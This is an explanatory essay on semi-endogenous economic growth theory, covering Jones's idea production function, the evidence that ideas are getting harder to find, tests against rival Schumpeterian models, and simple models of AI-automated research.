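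The exponent *φ* measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, old ideas help researchers find more. If it is negative, earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries, so each new one takes more work.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = *θR*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>1−*φ*</sup>

In semi-endogenous theory *φ* is less than 1, so the bottom of this fraction rises as technology improves, and a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. This happens even if old ideas make researchers more productive, as they do when *φ* is 0.5, because the flow of new ideas grows more slowly than the stock of existing ones.

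If *φ* is zero, constant research input produces equal yearly gains, the pattern that Philippon found in American TFP. But American research input was growing rapidly, so *φ* must be negative for the equation to reproduce that pattern.

For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research input grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at *λn*. If technology grows at a rate *g*, the bottom grows at (1 − *φ*)*g*. Setting these equal gives

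long-run growth rate = *λn* / (1 − *φ*)

Jones's rough estimate of *φ* for the whole American economy is about −2 if *λ* is 1, so technology grows a third as fast as research input. If research input grows 1% a year, technology grows 0.33%, and if research input stops growing, technology growth eventually falls to zero. If *φ* were 0.5, 1% growth in research input would produce 2% growth in technology.

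The formula includes the growth rate of research, not the amount. A government that doubles the number of researchers therefore raises growth only temporarily.

Suppose technology is growing at its long-run rate of 1% a year when research input suddenly doubles, then resumes growing at its previous rate. With *λ* at 1, technology growth jumps to 2% and slowly falls back to 1%. The table shows Jones's calculations of how long it takes to lose half of the extra growth. The last column, calculated from the same equation, compares the eventual level of technology with what it would have been without the doubling.

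| *φ* | Time to lose half of the extra growth | Eventual level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 203 years | 32 times as high |
| 0 | 41 years | twice as high |
| −2 | 14 years | 26% higher |
| −4 | 8 years | 15% higher |

If *φ* is close to 1, a temporary rise in growth lasts so long that people alive at the time could not tell it from a permanent one. If *φ* is −2, the rise mostly disappears within a working life.

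Growth may not return smoothly to a steady rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which part of the stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. If *φ* is negative enough, an economy with an unusually large stock of knowledge produces too few new ideas to replace the obsolete ones, and its knowledge falls below trend. New ideas then become easier to find, and knowledge rises above trend again. Growth can keep cycling this way instead of settling at a steady rate.

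In one example, where the population grows 10% each period and half of all knowledge becomes obsolete, cycles appear when *φ* is below −2.96. If only 2% of knowledge became obsolete, the threshold would be about −97 by the same formula. Le Van and colleagues describe the extreme cases as a stress test of the theory. Jones's estimate of −2 is in the stable range.

### Why the first models failed

In the models that Romer and others published in the early 1990s, *φ* was exactly 1. The stock of ideas then drops out of the growth formula, and growth is proportional to research input, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

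In 1995, Jones compared this prediction with the post-war record. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. The models implied that TFP growth starting at 1% a year should have risen to more than 5%. Actual TFP growth showed no clear trend. In Japan, the number of researchers more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while TFP growth fell.

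Ideas cross borders, so a country's growth depends partly on research done elsewhere. But the prediction still fails when countries are combined. The number of researchers rose in France, Germany, Japan and the United States, but TFP growth did not rise in any of them. Something else could have held growth down, but its effect would have had to grow exponentially to cancel the rise in research.

Setting *φ* below 1 removes the conflict, because each percentage gain in technology then takes more research than the last. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young accepted that the early prediction was wrong but proposed a different solution. A larger economy in such models makes more kinds of product, and researchers spread across them. The number of researchers per product, and therefore the growth rate, can then stay the same even as total research rises.

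The early models needed *φ* to be exactly 1. Jones's semi-endogenous theory instead needs exponential growth in the number of researchers, which may seem like another special assumption. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, and that exponential growth is natural for living things because they reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

Better education is unlikely to replace population growth. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, 20 years of schooling multiply it by about 2.7. But the next generation, with the same 20 years of schooling, would be no more productive.

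### How ideas and population sped each other up

So far the growth of research input has been taken as given, but for most of history it depended on technology. Jones and Romer show how this produces acceleration, using a model based on work by Kremer and the demographer Ronald Lee. With a fixed amount of land, set equal to 1, output per person is

output per person = *A* / *L*<sup>*b*</sup>

*L* is the number of people and *b* is land's share in production, between zero and one. More ideas raise output per person, and more people lower it.

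On the Malthusian assumption, population grows until output per person falls to subsistence, which is also set equal to 1. That makes *A* equal to *L*<sup>*b*</sup>, so population is *A*<sup>1/*b*</sup>. If each person finds *α* ideas a year, then

new ideas per year = *αL* = *αA*<sup>1/*b*</sup>

Because *b* is less than 1, the exponent is greater than 1. Each doubling of the stock of ideas more than doubles the flow of new ones, so growth accelerates.

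The equation is easiest to solve when *b* is a half. Population is then the square of the stock of ideas, and ideas grow at a rate of *αA*. If the stock starts at *A*<sub>0</sub>, after *t* years it is

*A* = *A*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *αA*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

This reaches infinity after 1/(*αA*<sub>0</sub>) years. In the table, *A*<sub>0</sub> is 1 and *α* is 1/10,000, so the stock of ideas would become infinite in year 10,000.

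| Year | Stock of ideas | Population | Population growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 7,500 | 4 | 16 | 0.08% |
| 8,750 | 8 | 64 | 0.16% |
| 9,375 | 16 | 256 | 0.32% |
| 9,688 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.64% |

Technology improves 32-fold, but output per person is the same in every row because population growth absorbs all of the gain. This matches the broad pattern before 1800.

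However, the loop does not always accelerate. Under the full equation, with *λ* and *φ*, population growth is proportional to *L* raised to the power *λ* − *b*(1 − *φ*). Growth accelerates only if this power is positive, which requires *λ*/(1 − *φ*) to be greater than land's share. Otherwise, ideas get harder to find too quickly for the extra people to make up for it.

This condition is a problem for the theory. Kremer and Jones both set land's share at a third, so if *λ* is 1, *φ* must be above −2 for growth to accelerate. But Jones's rough estimate of *φ* for the modern American economy is −2. At that value, population would have grown at a constant rate throughout the Malthusian era.

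Roodman's estimate of how strongly growth in world output accelerated fits a *φ* of about −0.35 if output per person stayed at subsistence. One equation can produce both acceleration and steady growth, but the period of acceleration and the period of steady growth seem to need different values of *φ*. Ideas may have been easier to find in the past, or something besides population may have helped growth accelerate.

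Jones's 1999 simulation relies on both possibilities. The number of new ideas found each year in the simulation rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier discoveries, which requires a positive *φ*, accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of output that pays for invention through patents, prizes and other rewards.

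Jones added changes in the inventors' share to make the simulation match the population record exactly. The factor of 245 is therefore not an independent measurement of how institutions improved, and it may include other causes that the model leaves out. Without the twentieth-century improvement in institutions, the simulated Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

### How falling fertility broke the loop

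Real populations cannot grow infinitely fast, so at some point new ideas raise output faster than the population can grow. Output per person then rises above subsistence. In Jones's simulation, this eventually lowers the birth rate.

People in the model divide their time between work and raising children. When wages are very low, people spend most of their income on subsistence, and higher pay lets them afford more children. When wages are high, time spent on children costs more in lost earnings, so people have fewer. At every wage level, death rates fall as people grow richer.

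Population growth therefore rises and then falls as people consume more. In the fitted model, it is close to zero when people consume $250 a year, in 1990 dollars. It reaches 1.8% when they consume between about $2,800 and $4,500, then falls to 0.8% at $20,000 and about zero at $50,000. The figures at the two ends rest on guesses, but the rise and fall match what happened in many countries.

Once better technology no longer speeds up population growth, research input stops accelerating. If research input then grows at a constant rate, the long-run formula implies that technology does as well. Growth therefore changes from hyperbolic to exponential, even though the way people find ideas has not changed.

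Sustained growth in living standards also depends on land. In the long run, income per person grows at (*λ*/(1 − *φ*) − *b*) times the rate of population growth, where *b* is again land's share. If *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is less than *b*, technology can keep improving without ever lifting people permanently above subsistence. For living standards to keep rising, *λ*/(1 − *φ*) must exceed *b*, which is also the condition for the loop to accelerate. This condition is easier to meet in a modern economy, where production depends much less on land.

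The theory explains the end of the acceleration better than it explains the steady growth that followed. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so population alone would have made growth slow down. Research input could grow steadily only if the share of people doing research rose fast enough to offset the slowdown in population growth, and nothing in the theory requires that.

### Where American growth came from

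Jones's 2022 accounting shows how much of American growth depended on such changes. GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones divides this growth among five sources.

| Source | Percentage points a year | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.5 | Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century |
| Employment | 0.2 | The share of people with jobs rose from 55% to 62% as more women took paid work |
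| Better use of workers' talents | 0.3 | Discrimination against women and Black Americans declined |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | A growing share of workers did research |
| Population growth | 0.3 | The labour force grew by about 1% a year |

The last two rows come from the idea production function. Jones assumes that *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is 1/3 and attributes 1% annual growth to new ideas, so research input must have grown by 3% a year. Because the labour force grew by 1% a year, the share of workers doing research must have grown by about 2% a year.

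Only population growth can continue indefinitely. Time in school is limited by the length of a life, and the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%. If the other sources run out and population keeps growing by 1% a year, income per person will grow by only 0.3% a year. Incomes would then take more than 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

Some of these sources have already weakened. Americans born in recent decades get no more schooling than those born in the 1970s. In the working-paper version of *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) reports that growth in American research employment fell from 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1% in 2003–18. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. With China and Russia included, growth slowed only from 3.2% a year in 1991–2003 to 3.0% afterwards. But some Chinese research may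 help China catch up rather than advance the frontier.

Population growth may not last either. In many rich countries, women have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking. If research input then shrinks too, the idea production function implies that technology will approach a fixed ceiling. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when research input begins to fall by 1% a year. With *λ* at 1 and *φ* at −2, technology would rise by at most another 59%.

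The slowdown could be a long way off, because few people now do research. Jones puts the number of full-time researchers at fewer than 10 million in a world of more than 7 billion people. As China, India and other countries grow richer, that number could rise between threefold and sevenfold, which would eventually raise incomes by 44% to 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Rich countries also have unused talent, since women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. AI that could replace researchers would remove the limit set by population.

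The prediction of 0.3% growth also depends on the assumed value of *λ*/(1 − *φ*). There is only one figure, the 1% contribution of ideas, from which to work out both this ratio and the growth of research intensity. Official counts probably miss much research, such as starting a new kind of firm. Jones and Romer considered values of the ratio from 1/4 to 2.

If everyone helps to find ideas, not just people with research jobs, research input has grown only about 1% a year. The ratio is then about 1, and long-run growth would be 1% a year instead of 0.3%. The accounting therefore gives good reason to expect some slowdown, but how large a slowdown is very uncertain.

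The steadiness of past growth also remains partly a coincidence. In 1995, Jones criticised earlier theories because they could fit the record only if several large changes happened to cancel out. The 2022 accounting has a milder version of this problem. Education, employment, research intensity and the use of talent all changed for different reasons, yet together they kept growth close to 2%.

### Growth from combining ideas

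*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) explains both acceleration and steady growth without feedback between ideas and population. In this model, people make new ideas by combining old ones, and each success can be combined again. Once inventors had the light bulb, for example, they could use it in desk lamps and headlights.

An online essay, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, shows how quickly the number of combinations can grow. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 possible pairs. People test every pair, and 1% of them are useful. In the next round, they test only the pairs they have not tried. The table continues the example, rounding the number of useful ideas down.

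| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

The number of ideas less than doubles in each of the first four rounds, roughly triples in the fifth, and grows ninefold in the sixth. If people could test every pair, the growth rate would rise without limit.

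But testing takes resources. The essay supposes that each test costs $1 million, in an economy with the United States' 2020 output of $21 trillion. Round 5 would cost $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of output, but round 6 would cost $153 trillion, about seven times output. From then on, growth depends on how many pairs people can afford to test. As Weitzman puts it, the limit is the ability to process an abundance of possible ideas, not the ability to generate them.

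Growth then becomes steady if the economy spends a constant share of its output on research. Each useful idea raises output, which funds more tests that yield more useful ideas. This phase doesn't require population growth, so it resembles fully endogenous growth theory rather than Jones's version.

It also depends on a constant success rate. Growth can slow or even stop if useful combinations become rarer or harder to test, and it can become explosive if they become easier to find. Weitzman's model shows why research effort would eventually become the bottleneck, but it does not show that growth would stay steady after that.

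Jones later combined Weitzman's approach with the idea that inventions vary in quality. The essay illustrates this by drawing the productivity of each combination from a bell curve. When the best existing method scores 0, one new combination in two is better. When it scores 1, about one in six is better, and when it scores 5, fewer than one in 3 million is. Improvements become much harder to find as the best method improves, but the number of possible combinations also grows very rapidly, and the two effects can balance to give exponential growth.

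This balance requires people to search the possibilities with almost no effort and spend resources only on the promising ones. That becomes implausible as the number of ideas grows. Just 266 ideas, combined in groups of any size, give about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. If testing each combination took resources, growth would slow down.

Weitzman's model fits the distant past less well. In its early phase, the stock of ideas is the only limit on progress, so the number of people should not matter. Yet in Kremer's comparison of regions cut off from each other by the sea, the larger ones had advanced further by 1500. That evidence is limited, but it fits the population loop better than a process driven by combining ideas alone.

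## Does the evidence on research support that theory over its rivals?

In almost every field that economists have measured, steady percentage growth has taken more and more research, as semi-endogenous theory predicts. The main rival theory can explain this for a whole economy, but not for single products such as computer chips. Statistical tests on whole economies have supported both theories. Recent studies of American firms suggest that a shortage of ideas may not be holding growth down.

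### How to measure research productivity

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers. If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays at 2% a year, research productivity has halved.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. In an example from Clancy, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number is 1,000 in both years. If half of the money goes to equipment and materials, the industry employs only 500 scientists, but the effective number is still 1,000 because it includes all research spending.

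Adjusting the spending only for inflation would make the industry appear to do four times as much research in 2000. Researchers' pay rises with everyone else's, so their productivity would seem to fall even if ideas were no harder to find. To adjust for pay, Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

Fully endogenous growth theory, in its simplest form, implies that research productivity stays constant, and this is the prediction they test.

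### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35% a year. By 2014, sustaining it took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold.

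The size of the decline depends on which research is counted. The main estimate covers about 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. The estimate falls to eightfold if only the part of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors is counted, and rises to 26-fold with a broader count. For Intel alone, the decline is 347-fold, but Intel was a young company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

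Kressel, whom Clancy cites, agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder, but objects that engineers have also improved chips in other ways, such as reducing their energy use. The chip figures are therefore better evidence about transistor density than about computing as a whole.

Crops are easier to measure because, as Clancy points out, an ear of corn is much the same today as it was fifty years ago. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while research productivity has fallen by 4% to 6% a year. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat.

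In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by years of life saved, and research by the number of clinical trials or scientific articles. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for cancer and heart disease, though NBER describes the medical results as more mixed than the others.

These fields might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined American companies, measuring research output by growth in sales, market value and similar measures. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies, by about 10% a year on average. Clancy reports similar findings for companies in China and Germany. But a company's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, such as entering a larger market, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from crop yields.

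### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues measure progress across the whole American economy by TFP growth. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, effective research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year, halving about every 13 years. The published paper, as quoted by the education website EdCentral, concludes that the United States must double its research effort that often to keep growth in GDP per person constant.

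These rates also give an estimate of *φ*, the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If *λ* is 1, the idea production function implies that

research productivity = *θ* / *A*<sup>1−*φ*</sup>

Research productivity then falls 1 − *φ* times as fast as technology improves. The table applies this rule to three of the cases. The growth rate for the whole economy comes from Philippon's TFP figures for 1933–2019.

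| Case | Growth in technology a year | Fall in research productivity a year | Implied 1 − *φ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4–6% | 2.7–4 |
| American economy | 1.6% | 5.1% | 3.2 |

The last row is close to the *φ* of −2 that Jones used to explain American growth. A 1% rise in TFP makes further growth about 3% harder.

Research productivity fell fastest in computer chips, yet chips have by far the smallest value of 1 − *φ*. Each 1% gain in density made the next 1% only about 0.2% harder, but the gains came so quickly that the difficulty built up. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research productivity fell so fast partly because the industry expanded that research so much. The large differences between the cases suggest that the value of 1 − *φ* for the whole economy could change as research moves from one field to another.

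### The theory that products spread research thin

The main rival theory builds on Young's proposal that a larger economy spreads its research over more kinds of product. Its supporters call it Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Its central equation is

growth rate = *θ*(*R*/*Q*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

*R* is research input and *Q* is the number of products. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers working on 100 products, or ten per product. If its population doubles, it has 2,000 researchers and 200 products. That is still ten researchers per product, so growth stays the same.

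If the number of products rises in proportion to the economy, *R*/*Q* depends on the share of the economy devoted to research. Raising research spending from 2% to 3% of GDP would increase growth permanently, whereas in semi-endogenous theory the increase would fade. Growth could also continue after the population stopped growing.

This result requires *φ* to equal exactly 1 and the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to the population, which Jones calls a "double knife-edge". If *φ* were 1 but products multiplied more slowly than people, research per product would keep rising and growth would accelerate.

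Bloom and colleagues studied single products mainly to test this theory. If research is productive but spread thin, a product that gets 18 times as much research should improve 18 times as fast. Neither chips nor crops sped up by anything close to the increase in their research.

Growth could instead come mainly from new products. Clancy cites Guzey and Rischel, who argue that progress comes more from inventing cars than from breeding faster horses. Research on each product could then become less productive while the economy kept finding new products as easily as before. But TFP growth reflects new products as well as improvements to old ones, and it did not rise when research increased 23-fold. The same applies to medicine, where years of life saved include the benefits of each new kind of treatment.

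New products may still spread some research effort more thinly. Jones has proposed a mixed version in which the number of products grows more slowly than the population and each product also gets harder to improve. In this version, as in semi-endogenous theory, long-run growth depends on population growth.

### Ha and Howitt's case for the rival

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared the two theories using American data for 1950–2000. TFP growth averaged 1.4% a year and showed no overall trend. Over the same period, the growth rate of the number of researchers in the five largest rich economies fell by more than two-thirds. Under semi-endogenous theory, this fall should eventually have slowed TFP growth. The share of American GDP spent on research and development (R&D) stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000, which fits the rival theory's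 explanation of steady growth.

They then fitted both theories to the data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used each to forecast TFP up to 2000. The semi-endogenous forecasts had almost twice the average error of the other theory's forecasts, because they predicted a slowdown while TFP growth was rising. But neither theory described the whole period much better than simply assuming a constant growth rate.

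The forecasts also ended during the computer boom. In the BLS figures, TFP growth roughly halved after 2007. That fits the semi-endogenous prediction better, but the slowdown came decades after research growth began to fall, so it could have other causes.

The result also depends on which research is counted. Defence and space projects made up more than half of American R&D in some years. Without them, the growth rate of the number of researchers shows little decline, and research spending rises as a share of GDP. Both findings favour semi-endogenous theory. Ha and Howitt reply that leaving out military research would be a mistake, because the computer and aircraft industries owe much to it. When they did leave it out, semi-endogenous forecasts also did worse.

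### What cointegration tests check

Many economic series drift upwards without returning to a fixed level, so two unrelated series can appear closely linked. A cointegration test checks whether a fixed combination of drifting series keeps returning to a stable level. For example, wheat prices in two neighbouring towns may drift, but the gap between the prices stays small because traders buy in the cheaper town and sell in the more expensive one.

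In semi-endogenous theory, growth is steady when *R*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>1−*φ*</sup> is steady. On a logarithmic scale, this means that

*λ* log *R* − (1 − *φ*) log *A*

should keep returning to the same level. In the rival theory, steady growth requires the share of the economy devoted to research to do so.

Ha and Howitt found no such link between research and TFP, but all seven of their measures of research relative to the size of the economy passed the test. They acknowledge that failing to detect a link doesn't prove there is none, especially if research takes a long time to affect productivity.

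Madsen (2007), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, also found evidence for the rival theory in about a century of data from rich countries. Ang and Madsen (2009), in *Can Second-Generation Endogenous Growth Models Explain the Productivity Trends and Knowledge Production*, found evidence for it in six fast-growing Asian economies between 1953 and 2006. The Asian results are less relevant to growth at the technological frontier, because these economies could grow by adopting existing technology.

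### Why later tests disagree

Kruse-Andersen (2017), in *R&D-Based Economic Growth, Directed Technical Change, and Environmental Policy*, extended the American data to 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion. Research spending stayed between 2% and 3% of GDP from 1960, but smoothed TFP growth fell from over 2% a year to less than 0.5%. If the research share determined growth, TFP growth should have stayed roughly constant.

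Kruse-Andersen traces Ha and Howitt's result largely to the 1950s, when the American research share jumped to a permanently higher level. In a statistical test, that jump can look like a return to normal from an unusually low level. The share appears to keep returning to a stable level in data starting in 1953, but the same test no longer shows this when the data start in 1960.

Kruse-Andersen then estimated how research, employment and productivity moved together between 1960 and 2014, using the official TFP series. For a constant workforce, when TFP rose by 1%, the share of GDP spent on research had to rise by about 3.5% to keep growth the same. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7% to 5.3%. The rival theory predicts zero, while Bloom and colleagues' figures imply about 3%.

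The results are less clear about the role of population. In one variant of the theory, the number of products still grows in proportion to the workforce, but each product becomes harder to improve, so growth slows even if the population keeps growing. Kruse-Andersen could not reject this variant using either of two TFP series, but did reject it using GDP per worker. The preferred semi-endogenous version predicts that growth in GDP per worker will eventually fall below 1.1% a year.

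Herzer's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (2020) reviewed 17 studies that compared the theories. Many supported the rival, but all had weaknesses. For example, in the published version of their work, Ang and Madsen used estimates to fill gaps in the Chinese research data from 1953 to 1959 and from 1961 to 1977. Errors in such estimates can hide a real link between research and productivity.

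The test's settings can also determine the result. The share of American workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, so it did not keep returning to one level. Yet a standard test classifies it as stable if it accounts for one year of past changes, and as drifting if it accounts for four. Herzer also points out that a constant research share is consistent with semi-endogenous theory as long as total research grows.

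Herzer's own tests, on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, favour semi-endogenous theory. But the result of such a test can change with the starting year or the number of past years it includes, so these records are too short to show which theory is right. The evidence from chips and crops is stronger because the rival theory predicts a huge rise in their growth rates that did not happen.

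### Are firms really finding fewer ideas?

Newer studies accept that research has grown faster than output, but question whether researchers have become worse at finding ideas. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *Rising Returns to R&D*, used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They found that the output a firm gained from additional R&D had risen sharply. They also found that innovations became obsolete faster as rivals replaced them.

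The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American policy organisation, describes a study by Teresa Fort and four colleagues in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It follows research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades, for all American businesses with employees outside farming. Bloom and colleagues divided a firm's growth by its research, so anything that slowed the firm also made its research look less productive. Fort and colleagues instead separated two steps:

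- **From research to ideas.** Firms found at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, and possibly more.
- **From ideas to growth.** The link between a firm's ideas and its growth remained strong and fairly stable.

Growth slowed because of a downward trend that affected all firms, whatever ideas they had, but the study does not identify what caused the trend. EIG suggests that ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, that slower workforce growth may have reduced the number of new firms, or that large companies may use political influence to limit competition. If any of these is the main cause, AI could produce many more ideas without raising growth much.

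One reply is that patents are a poor measure of ideas. Herzer calculates that the American stock of patents grew by 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. If knowledge had grown that fast, output per worker should have grown by 4.3% a year, but it grew by 1.6%. Firms may have patented smaller advances.

The stable link between ideas and firm growth weakens this objection, since smaller advances should help firms less. But a firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds much less to total output. The faster obsolescence that Ando and colleagues found suggests that such growth may have become more common. If so, research could become more profitable for each firm while doing less for the economy.

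The downward trend common to all firms is also hard to interpret. Firms benefit from ideas that other firms and universities discover. If those ideas became less useful, every firm could grow more slowly, and the slowdown would be part of the common trend. Fort and colleagues' results therefore cast doubt on the claim that each firm's own research is failing, but they don't rule out a wider decline in the usefulness of new ideas.

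Measures of scientific progress have a similar problem. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was stable during the twentieth century and has since risen slightly, but papers may now contribute less. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel science prizes went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about 50% today. This could mean that recent discoveries are less important, or that committees have a growing backlog of older discoveries to reward.

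### Which conclusions survive the measurement disputes?

TFP is an imperfect measure of technology, but the fall in its growth accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold decline in research productivity. The rest comes from a 23-fold increase in the amount of research. For research productivity to have stayed constant, TFP growth would have had to rise from 2% a year to 46%. No plausible error in the price indexes could account for a gap that large.

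Counting researchers is harder, because official figures miss much invention. If every worker contributes ideas, research input has risen much less than 23-fold. Even so, American employment more than doubled between 1960 and 2014 while TFP growth fell, so the ratio of TFP growth to the number of workers fell by more than half.

A rise in the number of products could explain that smaller decline, so single products are a better test. Unrecorded research could explain away the 18-fold rise in chip research only if the industry did 17 times as much unrecorded as recorded research in 1971 and no unrecorded research in 2014, which seems very unlikely. Even if *λ* were only 1/2, so that four times as much research found only twice as many ideas, the productivity of chip research would still have fallen by a factor of more than four.

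How research is counted matters more for corn. In Clancy's example, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while yields rose by the same amount each year. Bloom and colleagues instead counted research aimed at raising the yields of particular crops, and that research grew enormously. Both counts imply that percentage growth in yields became harder to sustain, but the second implies a much larger increase in difficulty.

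Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Measured by absolute gains, research productivity rose for computer chips but fell for the whole economy. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and so did the number added each year. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the yearly gain per researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. For the whole economy, Philippon finds that TFP has risen by roughly the same amount each year since the 1930s, so the yearly gain per effective researcher fell by a factor of about 23.

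The estimates of *φ*, about 0.8 for chips and −2 for the economy, reflect this difference. Semi-endogenous theory requires only that *φ* be less than 1, so it can be right even where researchers make larger absolute gains than their predecessors.

The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that steady percentage growth needs increasing amounts of research, but it does not show why. Clancy notes that discoveries may be getting inherently harder, or that research institutions may be getting worse. Companies have retreated from basic science, for example, and the scientific workforce has aged. If institutions are the main cause, reforms could make research more productive again, and estimates of *φ* from the past century would make future growth look harder than it is.

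## What happens in the models when AI does research but other inputs stay scarce?

In semi-endogenous growth models, growth jumps when AI does research, but the jump fades unless research input keeps rising faster than before. Growth accelerates without limit only if rising output can buy more of nearly everything that research and production need. If one essential input stays fixed, even unlimited AI labour can multiply total research input only up to a limit, which may be as low as double.

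### A single tenfold boost

Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when AI suddenly makes research input ten times as large, as if every researcher had gained nine equally able colleagues. Research input then goes back to growing by 3% a year. With *λ* at 1 and *φ* at −2, which is close to Charles Jones's estimate for the American economy, 1 − *φ* is 3 and

growth rate of technology = *θR* / *A*<sup>3</sup>

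Growth jumps to 10% a year because *R* is ten times as large. As technology advances, *A*<sup>3</sup> rises and growth falls, returning to 1% when *A*<sup>3</sup> is ten times what it would have been without AI. Technology is then about 2.15 times (the cube root of ten) what it would have been.

If *x* is the level of technology relative to the path without AI, then after *t* years *x*<sup>3</sup> = 10 − 9*e*<sup>−0.03*t*</sup>. The table uses this formula.

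| Years after the boost | Growth a year | Technology relative to the path without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.12 |

Technology advances as far in the first ten years as it otherwise would have in 50. But half of the extra growth disappears within about three years, compared with 14 years when research input only doubles, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

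The size of the gain depends heavily on *φ*. For computer chips, where 1 − *φ* is about 0.2, the same tenfold boost would eventually raise the level of technology 100,000-fold, if physical limits allowed it. Duplicated research reduces the gain. If *λ* is 3/4, growth in the first example jumps to 5.6% instead of 10%, and technology ends up 78% higher instead of 115%.

The results also depend on the choice of growth theory. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that nearly all models of automated research use the semi-endogenous approach. In the rival theory, which spreads research over more and more products, growth would stay ten times as fast as long as the number of products didn't rise to absorb the extra research, but the record of chips and crops is evidence against this prediction.

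### AI bought out of output

A single boost leaves out a feedback. AI runs on machines, and a richer economy can buy more machines. To include this, let output be *A* × *L*, technology times the number of workers, and suppose that society always spends the same share of output on research machines. The stock of machines, *K*, then grows as fast as output. Research input combines machines with human researchers, *S*:

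*R* = *K*<sup>*a*</sup>*S*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

The exponent *a* is capital's weight in research. If it is 0.3, 1% more machines raise research input by 0.3%. If technology grows at a rate *g*, and workers and researchers both grow at a rate *n*, then

- growth of output and of machines = *g* + *n*
- growth of research input = *a*(*g* + *n*) + (1 − *a*)*n* = *n* + *ag*

For steady growth, *λ* times the growth of research input must equal (1 − *φ*)*g*. Solving for *g* gives

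long-run growth rate = *λn* / (1 − *φ* − *λa*)

The table shows the result when *λ* is 1 and the population grows by 1% a year.

| Capital's weight in research | 1 − *φ* = 3 | 1 − *φ* = 1 | 1 − *φ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.37% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.42% | 2.5% | explosive |
| 0.9 | 0.48% | 10% | explosive |

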